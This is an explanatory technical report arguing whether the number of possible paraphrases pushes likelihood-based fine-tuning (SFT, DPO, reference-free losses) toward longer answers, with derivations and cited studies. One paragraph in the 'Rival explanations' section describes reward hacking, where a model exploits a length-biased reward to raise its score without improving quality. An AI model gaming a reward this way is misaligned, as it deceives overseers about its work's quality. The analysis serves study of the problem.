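# Paraphrase multiplicity as a cause of verbosity in likelihood-based fine-tuning

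## How a language model scores a whole answer, and how fine-tuning uses the score

Chatbots built on large language models often write longer answers than their readers need. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller collection of example answers or of comparisons between answers. According to *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026), both kinds of fine-tuning can favour wordy output.

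There are several competing explanations for why fine-tuned models tend to write long answers. Most focus on whoever judges the answers. A less familiar one is based on paraphrase multiplicity, the number of different strings of text that express the same answer. This number is vastly larger for long answers than for short ones, while many fine-tuning methods work on the probability of one exact wording at a time. The hypothesis is that the rapid growth in possible wordings with length pushes fine-tuned models toward long answers. No published paper seems to state the full hypothesis under that name, but its parts come from separate lines of work.

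### Tokens and the end token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

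$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $T$ the number of tokens. The total is the answer's sequence log-probability.

No probability exceeds 1, so no logarithm in the sum exceeds 0, and each added token either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. If the typical token has a probability of one half, a particular ten-token answer has a probability of about one in a thousand (a log-probability of −6.9), while a hundred-token answer has a probability of about one in 10³⁰ (−69). Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) state the general rule in *Semantic Uncertainty*, which is that a sequence's probability shrinks exponentially with its length, so its negative log-probability grows linearly. Across different texts this is only a tendency, because a long passage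 the model has memorized can easily score higher than a short, odd remark.

A language model keeps writing until it produces a special end token from its vocabulary or reaches a length limit. At every step, the end token is one option among all the tokens that would continue the answer. If it had a 1% chance at each step, answers would average 100 tokens, and halving that chance to 0.5% would double the average to 200. Real models are less regular, since the end token is very improbable in mid-sentence and much more probable after a finished paragraph. Alyosify and colleagues shorten answers by raising only the end token's score. When the model always picks its highest-scoring token, the shortened answer is the beginning of the one it would otherwise have written.

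Earlier words also affect where an answer ends. An answer that opens by promising seven tips is unlikely to stop after the second. Fine-tuning can therefore lengthen answers by making the end token less probable at natural stopping places, or by making the model favour openings that call for a long answer. The sequence log-probability reflects both effects because it covers every token, including the end token.

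### Training on examples and on comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training a model to raise the probability of example answers. For a prompt $x$ with example answer $y$, the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training averages this over the examples. The prompt's own tokens do not count toward the loss, Lambert notes, so the model learns to produce responses and not to predict users' questions. The example's end token does count, which is how the model learns when to stop. The loss also concerns one exact string. If some other wording of the same answer becomes more probable as well, that happens because the model generalizes from the string it trained on.

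Writing good example answers is laborious, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to compose one. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. To turn such marks into something a model can train on, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score $r$ and only the gap between two scores matters:

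$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer an even chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%.

A reward model estimates these hidden scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Its training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$, where $r(x, y)$ is the score for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, $y_c$ is the chosen answer, and $y_r$ is the rejected one. This raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring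 answers more likely.

Left to itself this can go badly wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it trained on. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

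The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and over answers that the model being trained writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over those same answers of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much more probable the answers are under the trained model than under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the trained model is penalized for drifting from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the language model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the output from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still used the penalty in 2026.

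### Two contrastive losses

Rafailov and colleagues' main contribution was a way to skip the reward model. The best possible solution to the penalized problem has a known form: it takes each answer's probability under the reference model and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that everything adds up to 1. Turning that around expresses the hidden score through the two models' probabilities. Write $g(y)$ for the answer's log-ratio, which is its sequence log-probability under the trained model minus its sequence log-probability under the reference model. Then

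$$r(x, y) = \beta \, \big[\, g(y) + \log Z(x) \,\big]$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when two answers to one prompt meet in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta \, [\, g(y_c) - g(y_r) \,] \big)$$

The loss falls as the chosen answer's probability, relative to the reference model, grows faster than the rejected answer's. Losses that raise one answer's score relative to another's are called contrastive objectives.

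A simpler variant drops the reference model and compares the raw sequence log-probabilities:

$$L_{\text{RF}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \big)$$

This is the summed reference-free loss, with $\beta$ now just a scaling constant. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists a method called CPO that combines this loss with an SFT term on the chosen answer. SimPO's own method divides each log-probability by the answer's length. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the reference-free comparison in the same way as DPO, but replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers.

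In DPO, the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so every answer initially scores zero, regardless of length. Under the reference-free loss, a long answer usually starts with a much lower score than a short one.

### Length and verbosity

Length is a count of tokens, and verbosity is length that adds nothing the reader needs. A three-sentence reply to a yes-or-no question can be mostly padding, while a four-page answer to a hard legal question can have none. Cutting length doesn't always make an answer more concise. If a reader requests five examples and gets three, in complete sentences, the answer is shorter but worse. Alyosify and colleagues similarly distinguish reducing output length from reliably controlling verbosity.

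Length also affects evaluation, because human and AI judges tend to favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) therefore fit a statistical model that predicts a judge's verdicts from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length between that answer and a baseline model's, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to get a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This only partly corrects for length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate still changes when the same model is instructed to write longer or shorter answers.

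### The hypothesis

A language model assigns probabilities to strings, but its readers mostly care about what the strings mean. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that is undecided between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". This uncertainty is unimportant because both sentences mean the same thing. They define the probability of a meaning as the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. In this report, an answer class is a set of strings that express the same meaning at the same level of detail.

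The size of an answer class grows quickly with the number of points the answer makes. If an answer makes $n$ points and each can be worded in $k$ ways, independently of the others, the answer has $k^n$ paraphrases. With ten wordings per point, a two-point answer has 100 paraphrases and a six-point answer has a million.

Suppose a model gives the two-point answer half the time and the six-point answer the other half, choosing evenly among the wordings of each. Any particular short string has a probability of 1 in 200, and any particular long string 1 in 2 million. The short string scores 10,000 times higher even though the model gives both answers equally often. If training on one pair of strings raises the long string's probability until it equals the short string's, and the model still chooses evenly among wordings, the long answer's wordings must together have 10,000 times as much probability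 as the short answer's. The model would then give the six-point answer practically every time.

This example illustrates the hypothesis, but it rests on the questionable assumption that a model keeps its variety of phrasing. The model could instead concentrate probability on the one long wording it trained on and become formulaic. The long string would then catch up in probability without any change in how often the model chooses the long answer. Real wordings are also not equally likely or independent, so an effective $k$ would be smaller than a count of acceptable phrasings suggests. Finally, $k^n$ does not depend on whether a point is worth making. A polite preamble and a closing summary can each be worded in many ways, so padding multiplies paraphrases just as content does, and the mechanism, if real, should produce verbosity as well as length.

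The closest earlier work concerns a problem with multiple-choice tests. In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Holtzman, West and colleagues point out that wordings such as "computer" and "PC" split a finite amount of probability between them, so a correct answer can score lower than a wrong one with fewer synonyms. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) quantifies this effect for each answer choice as the total probability of its synonym set minus the probability of the one string offered. Because having many paraphrases counts against an answer in these tests, the verbosity hypothesis requires a training step that overcompensates for that disadvantage.

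It is not obvious from the arithmetic whether training favors longer or shorter answers. Meng and colleagues argue that when the chosen answer is the longer one, a summed log-probability score forces the model to inflate the probability of long sequences. Outside language, *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) starts from the same fact, that longer sequences have lower total log-probabilities, but warns of an undue preference for shorter routes in programs that build a route step by step. The effect of SFT is even harder to predict, because its loss doesn't compare a long answer with a short one.

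### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that people like longer answers. Lambert writes that average users often prefer a long, complete answer to a terse one, and length can look like thoroughness to someone judging quickly, so a model trained to match such judgments will write more. If the labels cause the verbosity, training on pairs balanced for length should not lengthen answers, and training on pairs in which the chosen answer is usually shorter should shorten them. The choice of loss should matter little. Paraphrase multiplicity predicts some lengthening even from balanced pairs, at least under the summed reference-free loss, because pairs with a long chosen answer start with a larger gap in score to close.

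Another possible explanation for verbosity is reward hacking, which means raising the score that training optimizes without the improvement it was meant to measure. A reward model can easily learn to favor length, and optimizing a language model strongly for that reward may make its answers much longer than any annotator wanted. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) attributes excess length to this combination of a biased reward model and too little regularization, the restraint that a KL penalty provides. DPO has no separate reward model, but *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) treats its log-ratio as an implicit reward that can be exploited in the same way. Reward hacking would produce answers that are longer than the chosen answers in the data and that lengthen as $\beta$ falls, while the score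 keeps rising after quality has levelled off. If annotators' taste were the only cause, answers should stay roughly within the range of lengths that annotators chose.

The alternative explanation hardest to distinguish from paraphrase multiplicity is that the loss gives long answers more weight. A sequence log-probability has one term per token, so a 300-token answer contributes three times as many terms to an update as a 100-token answer. Meng and colleagues' argument is close to both explanations because it depends on long sequences having low scores, and the availability of other wordings is one reason for those low scores. Varying the number of acceptable wordings while holding length fixed would separate the two explanations. A multiplication table or a statute quoted word for word can run to hundreds of tokens with only one right wording. If token count is what matters, training on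 such text should lengthen answers as much as training on free prose of the same length. If paraphrases matter, the effect should be weak for such text and strongest where the phrasing is freest.

These explanations can all be true at once. If annotators slightly prefer longer answers, the chosen answers in their pairs will be a little longer on average. A loss that sums over tokens could then magnify the difference, either through its extra terms or through the paraphrases, and a weakly restrained model could learn to write answers longer than any in the data. A long answer from a fine-tuned model is therefore poor evidence for any one explanation.

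## Paraphrase counting under ordinary supervised fine-tuning

When the SFT loss is a plain sum of log-probabilities over every token of every example, the number of paraphrases does not push the model toward longer answers. This is because a long answer has more possible wordings, but each is rarer in the training data by the same factor.

### How the count cancels

The nat is a unit of information in which a choice among $k$ equally likely options carries $\ln k$ nats, so a choice among four wordings carries about 1.4. Suppose that text carries $h$ nats of free choice per token on average (measured values of $h$ come later). A class of answers $L$ tokens long then has about $e^{hL}$ wordings in common use, and each accounts for about $e^{-hL}$ of the class:

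$$e^{hL} \times e^{-hL} = 1$$

The number of ways to word a long answer does not affect how often long answers appear in the data. If a third of the people who answer a question write long answers, long answers make up a third of the training answers to it, whether there are a hundred ways to word them or a trillion.

SFT pushes the model to reproduce that third. Let $q(y)$ be the proportion of answers to a prompt that are exactly the string $y$. The average SFT loss is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_y q(y) \log \pi(y)$, which is lowest when $\pi$ matches $q$ on every string. A string's probability is the probability of its answer class $A$ times the string's probability within the class, so the loss splits into two sums:

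$$-\sum_A q(A) \log \pi(A) \;-\; \sum_A q(A) \sum_{y \in A} q(y \mid A) \log \pi(y \mid A)$$

The first sum depends only on how often the model gives each answer, not on how many wordings the answer has. It is lowest when the model's probability for each class matches that class's share of the data. The second sum covers the choice of wording within each class. Classes with many wordings contribute more to it because there is more to predict, but the weights $q(A)$ come from the data, so the model can't lower this sum by moving probability from one class to another. This follows from standard properties of cross-entropy, assuming the model can fit any distribution.

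If half the training answers to a prompt make two points and half make ten, and each point has four equally common wordings, there are 16 different short answers and 1,048,576 different long ones. The fitted model gives each short answer a probability of 0.5/16, or about 0.031, and each long answer 0.5/1,048,576, or about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. Any particular short answer is 65,536 times as probable as any particular long one, but the model still writes a long answer half the time.

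If training overshot and the model gave long answers 60% of the time, the average loss would rise by 0.02 nats per answer. The rise would be the same if the model gave short answers 60% of the time instead, or if there were only ten long strings rather than a million.

The cancellation is easier to see one token at a time. Suppose both kinds of answer begin with the same two points. After the second point, half the examples have an end token and half continue, so the loss at that position is lowest when the end token has a probability of 50%. The other eight points add many more terms to the loss, but those terms apply only to what is written after the answer has continued.

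Trained models behave roughly as this predicts. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) trained systems to translate German, Sinhala and Nepali to and from English. They sampled translations one token at a time from each model's own probabilities, and the lengths matched those of held-out human translations reasonably well.

The nearest evidence for general language models concerns meaning rather than length. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models, which have had no fine-tuning, are well calibrated over classes of meaning. Roughly, when 70% of a model's sampled answers share one meaning, that meaning is right about 70% of the time. The paper attributes this to the training loss being close to its minimum. This supports the idea that a model trained on exact strings also learns the right probabilities for their meanings, but a test of correctness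 can't show whether the model produces long and short answers in the right proportions.

### Why the likeliest string is short

In the example, each of the 16 short strings is more probable than any long one, and this would remain true as long as short answers made up more than one in 65,537 of the training examples. A method that searches for the most probable string will therefore return a short answer even from a model that usually writes long ones.

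Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, make this argument about bad training data. Suppose a sentence has 20 good translations, but some fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model's most likely string is still a good translation as long as that fraction is below a third. For a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ good versions and ten bad ones, the fraction would have to stay below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. One bad example in a trillion would be enough to make a bad output the most likely string, though sampling from the model would almost never produce it.

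The most common bad output of this kind is the empty string, an end token with nothing before it. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a search guaranteed to find a translation model's most likely output and tested it on 2,169 sentences for English-to-German translation. The most likely translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and almost always empty for those longer than 40 tokens. Setting a minimum output length didn't help much, because the search then tended to return translations only slightly longer than the minimum.

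Translation systems normally use beam search, which extends a fixed number of the best partial translations at each step and discards the rest. A small beam usually discards the empty translation early, because at the first step it scores worse than many ways of starting a sentence, but a wide beam keeps it. When Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, widened the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000, its translations shrank from 90% of the correct length to 31%, and more than a third were empty. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiments, ordinary beam search produced translations of about the right length, and they concluded that these systems depend on search errors to work.

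Paraphrases are only one possible cause of a model's preference for short translations. Murray and Chiang attribute it to the way a model scores sentences word by word. A full translation can beat an early end token only if the product of all its token probabilities is higher than the probability of that end token, so the model has to get the probability of stopping right before it has written anything. Their toy example nevertheless depends on synonyms. A model translating the French for "a helicopter" one word at a time splits the probability of "a" among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", while "an" can lead only to "autogyro", so "an autogyro" scores highest.

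Another possible cause is label smoothing, a common technique in translation that trains the model to spread a little probability over the whole vocabulary at every step. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, show that it implicitly penalizes length. Suppose the smoothing spreads 10% of the probability evenly over 32,000 tokens. Even a token the model is sure of then gets a probability of only about 0.9, while the end token gets about 3 × 10⁻⁶ at the first position. A translation of more than about 120 tokens therefore scores worse than an empty one, even if it has only one correct wording. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) also finds that smoothing lowers the probability of normal-length translations and raises that of empty ones.

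Label smoothing can't be the only cause of short outputs, however. The models whose output lengths Eikema and Aziz analysed were trained without it, and beam search still usually gave translations shorter than the human ones. The best evidence that paraphrases contribute comes from Yoshida and colleagues, who applied exact search to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and two fine-tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Guanaco, on 1,000 instructions. The most likely answer was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the original model, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. The prompts that got a non-empty answer from the original model were usually factual questions with one answer, while those that got an empty answer from Alpaca or Guanaco were generally open-ended. This pattern is expected if the number of good answers matters, but open-ended prompts also call for longer answers, and the comparison doesn't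 control for length.

Their translation model showed the same effect. As source sentences got longer, the empty translation became moderately less probable, but it was the most likely output more often because the probability of each individual good translation fell faster.

### Surface form competition

Surface form competition, the splitting of probability among synonyms in multiple-choice tests, is the same problem on a smaller scale. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in, so an option is not penalized just for being an unusual phrase, such as "whirlpool bath" where most people would write "bathtub". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. It lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation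 of a passage, from 57.6% to 53.5%.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* gives an upper limit on how many wrong answers this competition can cause. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the second option, its total would be 0.45 and the first would still win. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the answers from instruction-tuned models. For some models without instruction tuning, listing the options moved probability onto them but lowered accuracy.

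So surface form competition is probably a minor problem in a well-designed multiple-choice test. That is weak evidence about chatbots, because the effect depends on freedom of wording. Listing the options removes that freedom, and chatbots answer without such a list.

### Sharpening whole answers and sharpening tokens

Between sampling and searching for the likeliest string lies a range of methods that favour probable outputs to some degree. One is to raise the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescale so that the total is 1. Powers above 1 sharpen the distribution, and powers below 1 flatten it. If a class has a share $s$ and $N$ equally likely wordings, its weight becomes

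$$N \left(\frac{s}{N}\right)^{\alpha} = s^{\alpha} N^{1-\alpha}$$

The count $N$ cancels, as before, when $\alpha = 1$ but remains at any other power. Because $N$ grows exponentially with length, small changes in $\alpha$ have large effects.

Chatbots usually sharpen by lowering the temperature, which takes less computation than sharpening whole sequences. This raises each next-token probability to the power $\alpha$ and rescales at every step. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two procedures differ. In their example, a first token *a* has one continuation of probability 0.40, and a first token *b* has two of 0.25 each. Squaring the whole-sequence probabilities gives weights of 0.16 to *a* and 0.125 to *b*, while squaring the first-token probabilities gives 0.16 to *a* and 0.25 to *b*. Whole-sequence sharpening gives *b* less weight because its probability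 is later split between two continuations, which lowering the temperature doesn't take into account when the first token is chosen. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that, in general, sharpening whole sequences favours tokens whose continuations are less spread out.

The table shows the results of both procedures for the example with 16 short strings and 1,048,576 long ones, assuming that each of the four wordings of the third point begins with a different token.

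| Power $\alpha$ | Long answers, sharpening whole answers | Long answers, sharpening each token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75% | 53% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 25% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.0015% | 20% |

Token-by-token sharpening also shortens answers here, because the end token has a probability of 0.5 while continuing is split among four tokens with a probability of 0.125 each. But this effect depends on the wordings differing in the next token. If every version of the third point began with the same line break, lowering the temperature would leave stopping and continuing at 50% each, unless the model always took the top token.

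In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (October 2026) describe what happens when a real model approaches the whole-answer version. They fine-tuned models toward the distribution with $\alpha = 4$, using each answer's log-probability under the original model as the reward. The base model Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into answers so short that the researchers could not report an accuracy for it. The instruction-tuned version did not collapse, and solved 78.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 75.4% with low-temperature sampling. They think instruction tuning had given it a strong prior on answer length. In the formula, this prior would have made the share $s$ of abrupt answers small enough to offset their small $N$.

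Earlier methods targeted the same distribution without this problem, but Talwar and colleagues argue that this was only because those methods never approximated the distribution closely. The method in *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) needed an explicit correction. It grows 16 candidate answers in parallel and gives each finished candidate the average per-token penalty of the unfinished ones, so stopping early brings no advantage.

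In all these cases sharpening makes answers shorter. Paraphrases could make answers longer only if a training step flattened the distribution over whole answers, as in the first row of the table. Plain SFT neither sharpens nor flattens this distribution when the fit is good.

### Too little data, and errors about when to stop

No fine-tuning set contains a million wordings of one answer, and most contain only one answer to each prompt. A model that memorized its examples would still give short and long answers the right shares of probability, since each example would get a probability of one over the number of examples, whatever its length. The problem arises between memorizing and full learning, when the model has learned some of the variety in wording and has to estimate the rest.

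A half-trained model sometimes writes a token that no good answer would contain. If this happens once in a thousand tokens, about 90% of 100-token answers avoid such a mistake, but only 37% of 1,000-token answers do. Long answers without mistakes therefore lose a larger share of their probability than short ones. The model's answers will be shorter overall if it tends to stop after a mistake, and longer if it tends to ramble or repeat itself.

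Murray and Chiang's results don't clearly support their expectation that the bias toward short translations would be worse with less training data. With a beam of 50, the German–English system, which had the most data, produced translations at 90% of the correct length, while two systems with little data produced 89% (French to English) and 101% (English to French). The comparison is rough because the languages and model sizes also differed. Eikema and Aziz had very little data for Sinhala and Nepali, and their sampled translations were still about the right length.

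Errors in the end token's probability are a more plausible source of long answers. Suppose again that the right chance of stopping is 1% at every token, but that a model's estimate is 0.5% on half of all prompts and 1.5% on the other half. The estimates average 1%, as they should, but the answers average 200 tokens on the first half and 67 on the second, or 133 overall, where 100 would be correct. The overall average is too high because halving the chance of stopping adds 100 tokens, while raising it by half removes only 33.

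This bias does not depend on paraphrases and would also affect a recited multiplication table. Paraphrases might still increase it indirectly, because a good stopping place is probably harder to recognize in freely worded text, and larger errors would make answers longer. No experiment seems to have tested this. The bias is likely to be smaller in real answers, because a small error at a natural stopping place adds only a few tokens.

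Label smoothing shows how differently the same error can affect sampling and search. It adds 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the end token's probability at each step. This is enough to make the empty string more probable than a long translation, which matters for search, but it would cut short only about 0.3% of sampled 1,000-token answers.

### How developers average the loss

The cancellation holds for a loss that sums over tokens, but many training programs average instead, which gives some examples more weight. If an example $y$ has weight $w(y)$, the loss is lowest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $w(y)\,q(y)$, so length-dependent weights change the class shares.

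Suppose each point in the earlier example takes 25 tokens, so short answers have 50 tokens and long ones 250. An answer-averaged loss divides each answer's loss by its length. A short answer then has five times the weight of a long one, and the fitted model gives short answers 83% of the time instead of 50%.

A token-averaged loss divides the total for a batch, the group of examples behind one update, by the number of tokens in the batch. Developers often say this lets long examples dominate. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), which introduces a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, gives that as its reason for avoiding token averaging. It also says that averaging by example encourages brevity. As a compromise, it weights each example by the inverse square root of its number of masked tokens. If the same weights multiplied the summed losses in the example above, short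 answers would get 69%.

Token averaging tilts the model slightly toward short answers, because a long example increases the token count of its own batch and so reduces its own weight. With random batches of two, the fitted model in the example would give short answers 71% of the time. With batches of 64, it would do so about 50.5% of the time, and the bias practically disappears. Long examples do supply most of the terms in the token-averaged loss, but most of those terms only teach the model how to word the later points. The same is true of the summed loss, which gives the right shares of short and long answers.

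It comes back if developers group examples of similar length, as they often do to save computation. A batch of short answers then has a fifth as many tokens as a batch of long ones, and short answers get their 83% again. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of models trained on speech tokens, notes more generally that batches with fewer tokens give each token more weight. It also cautions that these weights don't directly determine the size of a model's updates, because the usual optimizer rescales them.

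A programming error can have a similar effect. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that several widely used training programs average the loss within small groups of examples and then average those averages, so a group with few tokens counts as much as a group with many. Fixing this in one program raised a model's average benchmark score from 48.3 to 49.1, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. These scores measure accuracy, so they are weak evidence about length.

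Developers disagree on which rule is best. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented fine-tuning recipe, reports that a summed loss gave the best average performance. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses both kinds of averaging, one in each of two stages. The first stage averages over all output tokens in very large batches, which is close to a summed loss. The second averages within each conversation first, to reduce the influence of long outputs.

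These percentages apply to prompts for which the data contain both short and long answers, or to prompts that the model treats as alike. If every prompt made the right length obvious, reweighting would change how well the model learned each kind of answer but not how often it gave one. Long examples could also lengthen answers even under a summed loss. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on hundreds of tokens of expansive prose might make it more expansive in general, even on prompts whose own examples were short. The cancellation argument can't exclude this because it assumes the model has unlimited flexibility.

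### Length copied from the examples

Plain SFT should therefore produce a model about as wordy or terse as the answers it was trained on. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) fine-tuned a model on only the 1,000 longest of Alpaca's 52,000 training examples, and that model's answers averaged 184 tokens. To compare it fairly with a model trained on the full set, the researchers had to match the lengths, so they used specially designed prompts to bring the second model's answers to 197 tokens.

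They also tracked the average length of one model's replies over repeated passes through the training data. Apart from an early stage, the replies got steadily shorter while the model won more of its comparisons. If paraphrase counting pushed SFT toward longer replies, more training should have lengthened them.

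## Paraphrase counting under contrastive objectives

SFT reproduces the proportion of long answers in its examples. Contrastive objectives have no such proportion to reproduce, because a preference pair records only that one string was preferred to another. Their effect on answer length depends on how the loss scores a string. If the score is relative to a reference model, as in DPO, the number of paraphrases cancels in theory, as it does under SFT. If the score is the raw sequence log-probability, the number of paraphrases does not cancel, and it favours long answers.

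### The ideal solution without a reference model

With the entropy bonus that Çağatan and Akgün use in place of the KL penalty, the goal of training is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's answers to a prompt. The constant $\alpha$, which has nothing to do with the sharpening power in the previous section, sets how much reward one nat of entropy is worth. The best possible solution is

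$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)/\alpha}}{Z(x)}$$

This follows because the quantity to maximize equals $\alpha \log Z(x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The solution does not depend on the model's starting probabilities, so two strings with the same reward get the same probability regardless of length. If an answer class $A$ contains $N_A$ strings that all have reward $r_A$, its total probability is therefore proportional to $N_A\, e^{r_A/\alpha}$.

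The previous section's example had 16 short strings and 1,048,576 long ones. If all have the same reward, the long strings together get 99.998% of the probability. The short strings' reward must be higher by $\alpha \ln 65{,}536$, or about $11.1\alpha$, for the two classes to be equally likely.

The entropy bonus in effect rewards answers that can be worded in more ways. A class with $N_A$ equally likely wordings gets an extra $\alpha \ln N_A$, which is $2.8\alpha$ for the short answer and $13.9\alpha$ for the long one. Each additional point with four possible wordings adds $1.4\alpha$, even if the point is padding.

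Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus in the derivation of DPO gives the summed reference-free loss, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. Çağatan and Akgün offer this as the theory behind SimPO, but they stress that two parts of SimPO, length normalization and the target margin, do not follow from it. The target margin is the minimum lead that the chosen answer's score should have over the rejected one's. They consider length normalization necessary because raw log-likelihoods would otherwise encourage severe length exploitation.

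They similarly warn that, in reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, a model can trivially raise the bonus by writing longer responses. They divided the bonus by length in their experiments to prevent this, so the results don't show how much longer the responses would have become without this change.

Taken literally, the ideal solution would produce mostly gibberish, which is much worse than verbosity. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A class of a million good answers could outweigh them only if gibberish had a reward more than $1{,}000\alpha$ lower. No realistic set of comparisons could establish a difference that large, so a usable model must have stopped far short of the ideal solution. The formula shows the direction in which the loss pushes the model, but it doesn't predict where training will end.

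### The ideal solution with a reference model

DPO's ideal solution, already given in words, also weights every string by its probability under the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Summing over the strings in a class gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\, e^{r_A/\beta}$, in which the number of strings no longer appears. There are a million long strings, but the reference model gives each only a millionth of the long class's probability. If the reference model writes long answers half the time and all rewards are equal, the ideal DPO model also writes them half the time.

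The table compares the two solutions when judges prefer the short answer to varying degrees, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 0.1.

| Short answer's lead in reward | Comparisons it wins | Long answers, no reference model | Long answers, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.998% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 73% | 75% | 0.005% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 2% | 0.00003% |

Without a reference model, the ideal solution is to write long answers 75% of the time, even though judges prefer the short answer in 73% of comparisons. DPO doesn't have this bias, but it greatly amplifies the judges' preferences. If they chose the long answer 52.5% of the time, the ideal DPO model would write it 73% of the time. A slight preference for length among judges could therefore make a model much more verbose, even without an effect from paraphrases.

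When judges prefer short answers, raising $\alpha$ makes the ideal reference-free model write long answers more often, because each paraphrase is then worth more reward. But lowering $\alpha$ should make reward hacking worse.

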